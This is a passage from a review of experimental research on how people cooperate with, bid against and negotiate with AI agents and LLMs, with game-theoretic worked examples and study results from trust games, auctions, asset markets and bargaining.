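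The instructions described the AI as being under development to care about outcomes much as people do, which may by itself have led participants to expect humanlike cooperation. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues either didn't explain how the AI reasoned or told participants that it earned money for an institution. Participants still didn't expect it to be less cooperative than a person, and in the trust game they still exploited it. The results for Chicken were less clear, because participants cooperated more than before.

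A trustor who sends money may be hoping to earn more, so a trustee might not see this as a favour. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game with three moves in which the second player could secure just as much by stopping as by going on. If that player went on, the first player chose between $1 for each of them and $2 for themselves alone. At the start, 91% of first players trusted the AI to go on, compared with 86% who trusted a person. When the second player did go on, only 22% shared the money with the AI, compared with 43% who shared with a person. Most participants who reached this last decision with the AI had therefore relied on it for a favour and then refused to return it. The exact rates are uncertain because only about 50 people in each group got that far.

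Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate with each other partly because both sides are giving something up. Someone who thinks a machine only follows its programming may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice, and may feel they owe it nothing in return.

### Guilt and the comparison with Japan

People who exploited a kind AI in the three-move game also reported significantly less guilt than people who exploited a kind human. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had taken advantage of a cooperative player reported average guilt of 1.5 if the player was human and 0.7 if it was an AI.

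These averages leave out anyone whose conscience stopped them from exploiting the other player. If guilt is why more people shared with humans, the people most prone to it are missing mainly from the human group, and the real difference in guilt is larger than 0.8. But participants reported their feelings after seeing the outcome, and some may have played down their guilt to justify what they had done.

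For the comparison between countries, Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan and reused the American results from 2021.

| | United States, with a human | United States, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees who shared | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Across the two games, 57% of Japanese participants expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 63% of Americans. Expectations again differed little, but people in the two countries treated the AI differently, which is further evidence that exploitation comes from preferences. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5, far above the American figure, and felt about as guilty when they exploited a human.

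Karpus and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that the exploitation seen in Western countries is "absent in Japan". Japanese trustees shared with the AI ten percentage points less often than with people. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that Japanese participants exploited AI less than Americans did is strong in the trust game but weak in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

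It's also unclear why the two countries differed in guilt. Japanese participants may have been more inclined to believe that machines have feelings. They may also have been more likely to think a person would lose money if the AI did badly. Nobody would have, so if they did think this, a false belief about where the money went would have made them kinder. The Japanese experiments took place in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, and people in either country may feel differently about AI now.

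### When taking advantage becomes a mistake

In a single round of Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 30 points more than cooperating whatever the AI does. Americans who defected were therefore not making a mistake, provided they didn't care what happened to the AI. Defecting can be a mistake when the game continues, because the AI can respond in the next round.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets R = 30 if both cooperate and P = 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 37 and the cooperator gets S = 0. After every round there is an 80% chance of another. This probability works as a discount factor, δ = 0.8, so a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point today, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64. Earning x in every round is therefore worth x/(1 − δ),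 or 5x.

If the AI cooperates unconditionally, a person's best response is to defect. Someone who always defects expects to earn 5 × 37 = 185, compared with 5 × 30 = 150 for someone who always cooperates.

Now suppose the AI cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Someone who always defects gets 37 in the first round and 17 in every later one:

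T + δP/(1 − δ) = 37 + (0.8 × 17)/0.2 = 105.

Cooperating still earns 150, so defecting loses 45 points. In general, cooperating with such an AI pays if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

If the chance of another round were below 35%, a selfish player would do better to take the 37 and accept the consequences.

| The person's plan | AI always cooperates | AI plays tit-for-tat | AI plays grim trigger |
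|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Defect once, then always cooperate | 157 | 133 | 37 |
| Always defect | 185 | 105 | 105 |

A person who is unsure which kind of AI they face has to weigh a gain of 35 against a loss of 45, so always defecting is worthwhile only if they are more than 56% sure that the AI will never retaliate. If the AI is forgiving, they can test it by defecting in the first round, cooperating in the second, and then defecting for good only if it hasn't retaliated. This plan earns about 179 against an AI that always cooperates and 133 against tit-for-tat. It beats steady cooperation if the person thinks there is at least a 37% chance that the AI will never retaliate. Forgiving quickly makes an AI pleasant to deal with, but it also makes trying to exploit it less risky.

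Anwar and Georgalos tested how people play this game against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In one group, 54 participants played seven games against it without being able to chat. The model kept no memory between games. It cooperated in the first round at least 98% of the time and usually played tit-for-tat afterwards, though it punished defection for longer than people did.

These participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. Cooperation broke down in 64% of their games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. About 40% of the participants were best described as always defecting. Someone who did so could expect to earn about 45 points less per game than a steady cooperator, or £3.60 less if that game counted for payment. The average participant in the whole experiment took home £14.89, including a £5 fee.

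Caring less about a machine can't justify always defecting here, because cooperating also earned participants the most money. Some may have defected to keep GPT-5.2's score down, but the stag hunt results suggest that few people will give up much money to do that. Others may have made a belief error, thinking that the model would tolerate defection or that it would defect whatever they did. Those who expected retaliation and defected anyway made a choice error. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, so it's unclear which error was more common.

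There was also no group in which people played each other without chatting. People often defect in repeated games with each other, and some of these participants would probably have defected against a human too. Many seem to have learned that defecting left them worse off, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

### How AI players respond

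The best way to treat an AI in a repeated game depends on how it responds to defection, which varies widely among AI players. Anwar and Georgalos cite Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels (2025) for the findings that, in such dilemmas, LLMs cooperate considerably more than people do and people cooperate less when they know they are facing an AI. Together, these findings might suggest that LLMs are easy to exploit.

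But a high rate of cooperation doesn't show whether a model would retaliate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing. One model, Qwen, cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma in about nine rounds out of ten. A model that would tolerate any treatment and one that would never forgive a defection behave identically as long as the other side cooperates, so someone who has played ten friendly rounds with an LLM has learned almost nothing about how it would respond to being exploited. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the models tested tended to settle into cooperation with cooperative strategies and to move towards defection against hostile ones.

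An older model, GPT-4, was especially unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then cooperated every time. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. In each round, both players got 8 if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a person would get 82 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, 55 by defecting throughout, and 10 by defecting in the first round and cooperating afterward.

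GPT-4's behaviour also depended on the prompt. It started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. Many of Karpus and colleagues' participants similarly took advantage of a partner they expected to cooperate.

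LLMs' behaviour in trust games also depends heavily on their instructions. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play a trust game against themselves in late 2023 and early 2024. The sender could pass on up to 12 points, and the receiver chose how much to return. In a single round, the models without special instructions sent about as much as people did. ChatGPT-4 was more trusting and returned more than the human comparison group of 82 women from an earlier experiment. When told to play selfishly, all three models sent and returned less than people did.

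Changing this instruction had a larger effect than switching from one model to another. A person who trusts a chatbot because it was generous last time may therefore be relying on a line in a prompt that the chatbot's owner can rewrite. Ou and colleagues also found that the models' reactions to the other player's moves looked more random than systematic. These models are old, but they show why a person might fail to predict an LLM even after studying its moves carefully, since an unstable player follows no reliable rule that the person could learn.

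Algorithms that learn entirely from their own payoffs can be much less cooperative than LLMs. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects each move to earn in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + δ × best value available next).

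Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much the latest result counts. The program usually makes the move with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often as training goes on. Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of these programs for up to a billion rounds and compared them with pairs of people playing the same games.

The 12 versions of the game differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and the discount factor. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version with a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. With far more random exploration during training, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in two versions where cooperation was very attractive, but still less in the other ten.

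Kasberger and colleagues didn't have people play against the algorithms, but the strategies they found allow some predictions. Like people, many of the algorithms learned tit-for-tat. Others learned win-stay-lose-shift, which means cooperating only if both players made the same move in the previous round. In these games, a player who defected earned 50 if the other cooperated and 25 if both defected. A person who always defected against win-stay-lose-shift would earn 50 and 25 in turn, an average of 37.5. They would therefore gain by exploiting the algorithm if steady mutual cooperation earned them 32 per round, but lose by it if cooperation earned them 40 or 48.

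Some algorithms settled on a strategy that people hardly ever use, cooperating only if both players defected in the previous round. Someone who kept cooperating with such an algorithm would earn 12 in almost every round. The best response is to defect every time, which again earns 50 and 25 in turn. People who expect an AI to return their cooperation, as most of Karpus and colleagues' participants did, would lose a lot of money before they worked out the algorithm's rule. These calculations assume that the algorithm has stopped learning. The mix of strategies also depends on training. When Kasberger and colleagues had algorithms switch partners within larger groups, this strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common.

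### When the label makes little difference

People don't always treat machines worse than they treat other people. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a single chat before the first round raised participants' cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. Participants who chatted with the model before every round cooperated about eight percentage points more than people who chatted with each other before every round. Anwar and Georgalos see no sign in these results that participants cooperated less because their partner was a machine.

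This comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is an AI. GPT-5.2 almost never defected first, so participants had less reason to stop cooperating with it than with a person. The two groups also played in different cities, and participants could chat for 120 seconds with the AI but only 40 seconds with a human. The gap was only marginally significant overall and was no longer detectable in the last three games.

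*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested the effect of labelling a player as an AI rather than a human while keeping that player's behaviour the same. Its 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. Each player had 100 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pot, which grew by half before the four players shared it equally. The screen labelled the program as either a human or an AI. In some groups the program always contributed everything, in others it matched the group's previous average, and in the rest it contributed nothing.

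Contributions started at between 40 and 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was less than half a token, and the data rule out an effect larger than about four tokens. Participants' beliefs about what the others had contributed were also nearly identical, and close to the truth. Mutzner and colleagues chose the equivalence test after registering their plan. Some participants (19%) doubted what they had been told about the group, but excluding them didn't reveal an effect.

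The result seems to conflict with the experiments in March's review, in which contributions fell by about half when people played with computers instead of other people. In those experiments, computers usually replaced all the other players, while here two of the other three were still human. Each token in the pot returns 0.375 tokens to every player, so the other three gain 1.125 in total. If one of them is an AI whose earnings don't matter to the contributor, 0.75 still goes to people, so someone who contributes out of kindness has a third less reason to do so.

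Losing a third of the reason to help others should still lower contributions somewhat. If about 20 of the 40 tokens people typically contribute come from concern for others, as older experiments suggest, the drop might be about 7 tokens. This rough estimate combines different experiments, but it is larger than any drop consistent with the data, so the human majority probably isn't the whole explanation.

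Mutzner and colleagues point to the feedback participants received. After each round, participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings, so they couldn't tell how much the AI had contributed. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, a trustee knew that the AI had been generous and could take its money without hurting anyone else. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, participants couldn't exploit or punish the AI alone, because contributing less would also hurt two other people. Even when the program contributed nothing, the others didn't contribute detectably less. If participants hardly noticed a player who never contributed, they may not have given much thought to its label either.

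Mutzner and colleagues didn't run a version in which participants could see each player's contribution, so this explanation is untested. They also cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Cooperation was lower than with human partners. Letting players punish each other did not close the gap, which closed only when they could also reward each other.

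## Bidding against AI in auctions and contests

The rules of an auction determine whether a person loses money by misjudging how high an AI bidder will go.

### When a rival's bids matter

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £90 to one bidder, who knows this for certain and wouldn't change their mind if others valued it differently. Economists call this a private value. The bidder should bid £90. Bidding £100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between £90 and £100, in which case the bidder wins but pays too much. Bidding £80 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between £80 and £90, in which case the bidder loses a painting they could have bought for less than £90. Since £90 is the best response to anything an AI might bid, a bidder who follows this rule loses nothing by misjudging the AI.

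People still make mistakes in these auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) compares LLMs with human bidders in earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, people bid their value about half the time and more than their value about 40% of the time. No belief about the other bidders can justify bidding more than the object is worth, so people who overbid either made an error in choosing their bid or enjoyed winning enough to pay for it.

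In online auctions with automatic bidding, a buyer enters a maximum, and the site raises their bid only as far as necessary. Some buyers use sniping software, which bids in the last few seconds. Sniping works mainly because amateurs raise their bids a little at a time and have no chance to answer a late one, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024). A buyer who enters the most they would pay at the start should lose only to someone willing to pay more. LLMs can also snipe. In a simulated marketplace that Shah and colleagues built, LLM bidders made 63% of the decisive bids in the last period when the closing time was fixed, but only 7% when a late bid extended the auction.

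In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Bidding the full value earns nothing, so bidders have to bid less and hope that nobody beats them. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and bidders care only about their average earnings, the equilibrium bid with n bidders is

bid = value × (n − 1)/n.

Two bidders each offer half of what the object is worth to them, and five bidders each offer 80%.

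Suppose a person who values an object at 90 bids against one AI. The AI bids half its value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. If the person believes that the AI's bids are spread evenly between L and H, the best bid given that belief is (90 + L)/2, or H if that is lower.

| Where the person thinks the AI will bid | Person's bid | Real chance of winning | Average earnings | Cost of misjudgement |
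|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 (correct) | 45 | 90% | 40.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 80 | 45 | 90% | 40.5 | 0 |
| 40 to 80 | 65 | 100% | 25 | 15.5 |
| 0 to 30 | 30 | 60% | 36 | 4.5 |

The person in the third row thinks the AI never bids low, and pays 65 when 50 would always have been enough. The person in the second row also overrates the AI's bids but loses nothing, because a wider spread makes winning less likely without changing the proportion by which each extra pound improves the chances. Overrating an AI therefore costs people money here only if it leads them to rule out low bids from the AI.

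Human bidders usually bid more than the equilibrium in first-price auctions. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model that Shah and colleagues tested, bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount in the private-value auctions where they had usable data. Such a model probably bids less aggressively than a person, so people may also be wrong to expect a cleverer bidder to bid higher.

### Human bids under a computer label

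If people bid less against a computer, they may be responding to its bids or to the fact that it is a computer. Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015), in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding*, kept the bids the same for human and computer opponents. One group of students played 30 first-price auctions against two other people at a time. A week later, a second group played against computers that repeated the first group's bids. Players learned only whether they had won and what they had earned, so they had little chance to work out how their rivals were bidding.

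Students who faced computers had weaker emotional reactions, which Teubner and colleagues measured through the skin. Before they bid on an object that was worth a lot to them, their heart rates rose 1.8% above the resting level, compared with 3.9% for students who faced people.

However, their average bids were nearly identical. Teubner and colleagues found lower bids against computers only after adjusting for heart rate, and the difference was about 3 units on objects worth between 60 and 110. This difference is hard to interpret because the type of opponent also affected heart rate. The experiment is good evidence that people find computers less exciting to bid against, but weak evidence that they bid less as a result.

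Teubner and colleagues also cite an experiment by van den Bos and colleagues in which the label did change bids. The object was worth the same to everyone, but nobody knew exactly how much. The winner of such an auction is often whoever overestimates the value most, so people who don't allow for this pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. Participants overpaid when they faced other people but not when they faced computers. If they knew how to bid sensibly against a computer, they may have overpaid against people because they wanted to beat them, which would be a preference rather than an error.

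### The all-pay trap

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Lobbying is a common example, since the losing side doesn't get its money back. When bids are open and players can keep raising them, both sides can end up bidding more and more to avoid losing what they have already bid.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, the leading bid is 100, and a player has bid 95. The player loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces a similar choice between losing 100 points and bidding 110 to lose only 10, so the bidding can continue far beyond the value of the prize.

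Whether to raise depends on how likely the other player is to give up. Call this probability q, and suppose the player at 95 will try one more bid and then stop. Bidding 105 earns

q × (−5) + (1 − q) × (−105) = 100q − 105,

which is better than −95 if q is above 10%. The threshold would be the same with a leading bid of 20 or 500, because the player loses what they have already bid in any case. At every step, one more bid looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the opponent is about to stop. A wrong belief about an AI's persistence can therefore be very expensive.

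### Descriptions and opponents in a live auction

Ferraz and Houf used this kind of auction in the experiment that separated information effects from opponent effects. They recruited 1,395 people in the UK and paired each with another person or an AI agent, making 1,033 pairs. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points, and bids rose in steps of 5. Either player, including the leader, could raise at any time. Only the trailing player could give up, and a round also ended if that player did nothing for ten seconds.

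Ferraz and Houf built two agents from about 104,000 decisions by 206 human pairs. They trained the first to imitate typical human play. In training the second, they gave more weight to decisions that had led to above-average earnings, but kept it close to the first. Participants saw the agents described as "an AI trained to imitate humans", "an AI trained to play optimally", or simply "an AI". Every description was true, so participants who read that they would face a human did face one. The table shows the number of pairs of each kind.

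| What participants read about the opponent | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| A human | 206 | – | – |
| An imitating AI | – | 52 | – |
| An optimising AI | – | – | 55 |
| A human or an imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| A human or an optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| An imitating or an optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
| A human or an AI | 52 | 60 | 58 |
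| An AI | – | 55 | 53 |

Comparing cells in the same row gives the opponent effect, and comparing cells in the same column gives the information effect. Ferraz and Houf combined all these comparisons in one regression:

price = α + β × (opponent faced) + γ × (opponents named as possible).

The price is the winning bid, averaged over a pair's 30 rounds. α is the price when participants read only "an opponent" and faced a human. β is the opponent effect, and γ is the information effect. Ferraz and Houf estimated the median price rather than the mean because a few pairs bid very high amounts. Half of all pairs averaged 50 points or less, but 14.2% averaged more than the prize was worth, and 3.8% averaged at least twice its value.

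The starting price, α, was 56.2 points. Since the prize was 100 points, each point is also 1% of its value.

| | Change in the median price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentions a human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Description mentions an optimising AI | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| Description mentions an imitating AI | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Description mentions "an AI" | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Opponent is the imitating AI | −9.3 | 0.016 |
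| Opponent is the optimising AI | −9.3 | 0.004 |

The predicted price is therefore 56.2 − 9.3 = 46.9 for a pair facing the optimising agent when the participant has read only about "an opponent". With the same agent, the predicted price is 38.1 when the participant has read that the opponent is an AI trained to play optimally.

The generic label "an AI" had no detectable effect, but the estimate of −3.2 is imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. A law that only requires companies to disclose that they use an AI might therefore change bidding less than the words they choose to describe it.

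The regression assumes that being certain of facing a human has the same effect as having an even chance of it, which may not be true. The timing of the sessions is a bigger concern. Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions by session instead of by participant, and the large session in which everyone knew they faced a human came first because it supplied the training data for the agents. Some of the 6.7 points could reflect who happened to sign up for that session.

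### Fewer truces with the agents

Prices with an agent started higher, with a first-round median of about 75 compared with 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, they had fallen below the prices between two people, and they stayed there.

Lower prices leave more of the prize for the players, but both players finished with positive earnings in 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. The 5.1% figure doesn't show how often people lost money to the agents, because it also excludes pairs in which the person made money but the agent didn't.

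The best outcome for two players is to take turns winning with a single bid of 5. Over 30 rounds, each would win 15 times and earn 15 × 95 = 1,425 points. At the experiment's rate of a penny for every five points, that is £2.85, more than the £2.10 fee for taking part. Some human pairs settled into a similar pattern.

The agents couldn't take turns in this way, because Ferraz and Houf programmed them never to give up when they were only one step behind. An agent that had bid nothing, for example, always countered a bid of 5. Both agents were also trained on data from people who seldom reached a truce. Both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 training pairs. A person who expected the agents to take turns because it was advantageous was therefore wrong, but might have been right about an agent designed to cooperate.

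### Raising while ahead

The trap explains why people raise when they are behind, but a player who is already winning can also raise, needlessly increasing their own payment. Ferraz and Houf found that, excluding the opening bid, these re-raises made up slightly more than half of what the typical participant added to the price.

The labels changed the number of re-raises but had no clear effect on responses. Participants who read about a possible human made 0.6 more re-raises per round and no more responses. Those who read about a possible optimising machine made 0.7 fewer re-raises, and their small fall in responses was not statistically significant. Ferraz and Houf didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

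A re-raise can make sense as a threat. A player who is one step behind has to add 10 points to take the lead, which is worthwhile if the chance that the leader then gives up is above 10%. After a re-raise, the same player has to add 15 points and needs a chance above 15%. In general, a player who is k steps behind needs

q > 5 × (k + 1)%.

Each re-raise makes another raise less attractive to an opponent who responds to cost. People may re-raise less against an "optimal" machine than against a person because they think only the person can be intimidated, or because they enjoy fighting a person.

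### What participants believed about the opponent

Mentioning a human raised prices even though most people ended up thinking they had played a machine. After the last round, Ferraz and Houf paid participants 15 pence for correctly guessing what they had faced, and 78% guessed an AI. So did 67% of those who had faced a human, and 61% of those whose instructions had said for certain that the opponent was human. This suggests that the labels didn't work by convincing people that they were playing a human or a machine.

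The labels didn't change how quickly people answered a bid, or how much the speed of the opponent's bids affected their decision to continue. The effects also didn't clearly depend on age, risk tolerance, use of AI or attitudes towards it.

This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require a lasting belief that the opponent is human. It is weaker evidence about what participants thought early on, because they made the guess after 30 rounds. A player's best response depends on how the opponent will bid, not on what the opponent is, but nobody asked participants how likely they thought the opponent was to give up. Someone could believe throughout that they were facing a machine and still expect it to hold out longer after reading the word "optimally".

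Ferraz and Houf suggest that an opponent who might be human may arouse a competitive motive, which is a preference, while an optimal machine may create the belief that bidding aggressively is futile. If people simply cared less about beating machines, the generic AI label should also have lowered prices, so the results fit a reaction to the word "optimally" better than a reaction to machines in general.

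### Whether holding back was a mistake

Participants who expected a nearly perfect opponent were wrong about the optimising agent. "Optimally" accurately described its training goal, but Ferraz and Houf don't claim that it played an optimal strategy. It won 49.9% of its rounds, compared with 51.3% for the imitating agent. Over the 30 rounds it averaged +171 points, against −12 for the imitating agent, but its median result was a loss of 85. It learned from the better decisions people had made against each other, which sometimes meant pushing and sometimes meant stopping at the right moment, so it still played in a fairly human way.

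They were also wrong if they thought raising was futile. The agents never gave up when one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while ahead. If a player has bid 40 and the agent has bid 45, raising to 50 costs the player another 10 points and cannot win the round on its own. Raising twice in quick succession, to 55, costs 15 more points and puts the agent two steps behind, where it may give up. If it gives up more than 15% of the time, the two raises are worth it.

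Against these agents, raising once and then holding back was therefore worse than pushing hard or giving up straight away, either of which would have been reasonable. Giving up straight away left a player with a balance of zero, which was better than the optimising agent's own typical result. Whether pushing hard earned more than that depends on how often the agents gave up when two or more steps behind. The prices alone can't settle this, because a lower price may mean that the person saved money or that they let the agent win cheaply.

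Most participants seem to have learned that re-raising worked. Against either agent, they made about ten more re-raises and three fewer responses per round than against a human. Part of the increase in re-raises may be because the agents took longer to bid, which left people more time to click again. Either way, the optimising label reduced re-raises by only 0.7, so it probably did people little harm once they had seen how the agent played.

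When two people compete, both can save points by holding back, even if they do so only because each wrongly suspects the other is a machine. This could have happened in 27 pairs, where both players were human and both had read that their opponent might be an optimising machine. But across the whole experiment, the share of pairs where both players finished ahead was 4.6 percentage points lower with the optimising label, so there is no sign that the label helped players reach a truce.

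The stakes also make it hard to call either behaviour a costly error. A difference of 8.8 points is worth less than 2 pence to the winner of a round. Participants couldn't lose money, since those who finished below zero received no bonus. Someone 300 points down with one round left could bid as high as they liked for free, so some of the wildest bidding may have been a sensible response to this rule. People who have to pay their losses might be more careful, whatever the label.

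### Trading algorithms and price bubbles

Markets for shares pose a similar problem, because a price that looks foolish can be worth paying if somebody else will pay more. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they think an algorithm may be in the market. They used a standard laboratory market in which six people trade a share for 15 rounds. The share pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 units at random after each round, an average of 24, and is worthless at the end. With k rounds left, its fundamental value is

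24 × k.

The total payment a buyer can expect from a share starts at 360 and falls by 24 each round. All the traders can work this out, yet prices in such markets usually rise far above this value and then crash. A buyer who pays 200 with five rounds left can expect only 120 in payments, so buying makes sense only if they expect to resell the share at a high enough price. Someone who expects the other traders to be rational has no reason to buy at that price.

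Farjam and Kirchkamp asked 12 people how they thought a trading algorithm would behave. They showed everyone in the main experiment a word cloud of the answers and explained that they had programmed the algorithm to match it. They told one group that its market had only human traders, and another that its market might include an algorithm, although it didn't. To make that statement true, a third group traded in markets that did include one. Participants also knew that another person would receive any money the algorithm earned, which made it less likely that differences in behavior came from a change in preferences.

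Prices stayed closer to the fundamental value when people thought an algorithm might be present. Both groups had only human traders, so the difference came from what traders were told. Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that the possibility of an algorithm reduced bubbles at 20,000 to 1. This probably overstates the certainty, because each group had only 12 markets and the statistical model doesn't fully account for differences between them. It includes constant differences in price level, but not differences in how steeply prices rise and crash that are unrelated to the possibility of an algorithm.

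The possibility of an algorithm had this effect even though only 13 of the 72 participants who knew of that possibility thought, after two full sessions of trading, that an algorithm had been active.

Farjam and Kirchkamp leave open whether people were calmer or expected others to trade more rationally. An experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, which they cite, makes the second explanation plausible. Bubbles were smaller when participants were reminded that all the other traders had answered the same questions about how the market worked. None of the traders were computers, so believing that others understand the market seems to be enough to restrain people.

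A smaller bubble reduces how much people who buy at high prices lose to the sellers. It doesn't make the traders richer as a group, because the shares pay the same whatever they cost. Anyone who expected to sell at the top may therefore do worse when the other traders believe an algorithm is trading.

In *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues review the research and describe the evidence on the effects of announcing algorithmic traders as mixed. Grossklags and Schmidt found that prices were more accurate when people knew an algorithm was trading than when the same algorithm traded unannounced. But Angerer and colleagues found that telling people an algorithm might trade made no difference when none did. Their algorithm was an arbitrage trader, which profits from price differences between two related shares. People who expect such a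 trader have a reason to keep the two prices in line, but less reason to think that both are too high.

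## Negotiating with an AI in words

People learn about a rival in an auction mainly from its bids, but a counterpart in a conversation can also give reasons for a price, mention another buyer or be charming. A person then has to decide how much weight to give each of these. According to Fu and colleagues, Walmart already uses AI chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, and the fashion retailer ASOS has a bot called Nibble that haggles with customers.

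A negotiator's reservation price is the most they would pay as a buyer or the least they would take as a seller. If the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the range between them is the zone of possible agreement. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a house with an asking price of $240,000, where the seller would take $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. Any price in this $10,000 zone leaves both sides better off than no deal, but the buyer wants the lowest price in it and the seller wants the highest, and neither knows the other's limit.

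Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $225,000 or $230,000, and the seller says that $230,000 is the lowest possible price. If a seller with the lower minimum would always say the same thing, the buyer learns nothing. If such a seller would bluff only half the time, the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. How much the buyer learns depends on how often a seller would bluff, and most people have far more experience with human sellers than with AI ones.

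An opening price can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards it even if it contains no information. Tone can mislead people too, as the smiles did in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, because a friendly chatbot may be able to concede far less than a stern one.

### How people respond to AI negotiators

In *Bargaining with algorithms*, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people moved their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer than when a person did. Fu and colleagues report that this was because participants thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds, who can least afford to overpay. The purchases were imagined, so the experiments don't show how much money anyone would lose.

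It is a mistake to assume that an algorithm will offer the right price just because it knows that price. A seller's software may have records of thousands of sales and so be well informed, but a seller who knows the market still has a reason to ask for more than they would accept.

People may also expect negotiating with an AI to be less pleasant than negotiating with a person. In a study of job negotiations by Sondern and colleagues (2025), participants read about a negotiation and expected less trust and less satisfaction when the other party was an AI. Giving the AI an avatar didn't remove the difference.

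Low trust could lead to worse deals when a negotiation covers several issues. For example, a candidate might be negotiating remote work and a start date with an AI that represents the employer. Getting their way on remote work is worth 6 points to the candidate and 2 to the employer, and these values are reversed for the start date. Each side gets 4 points if they compromise halfway on both issues, but 6 if the candidate gets remote work and the employer gets the start date. They can find this trade only if one side reveals what matters most to it, and a candidate who distrusts the AI may keep quiet. Being open is also risky, because the AI could demand a large concession in return for remote work. Sondern and colleagues measured expectations, so it remains unclear whether people actually hold back.

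*Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which participants played suppliers negotiating with a ChatGPT-based buyer. The chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when it negotiated competitively rather than collaboratively. The suppliers may have read toughness as a sign of strength, or they may have correctly judged that this chatbot wouldn't concede. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because a negotiating style changes both how a counterpart sounds and what it will accept.

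Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe the evidence as mixed on whether people react to an AI's tone as they would to a person's. Even research on human negotiators has produced conflicting results. In one study they cite, negotiators who showed warmth got worse prices, while in another, positive emotion won concessions and helped close deals.

The most direct evidence on outcomes comes from *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), in which people acted as retailers and negotiated with LLM suppliers over the quantity and wholesale price of stock. Fu and colleagues report that in most conditions the results looked much like those between two people. The LLM suppliers won higher prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk freely.

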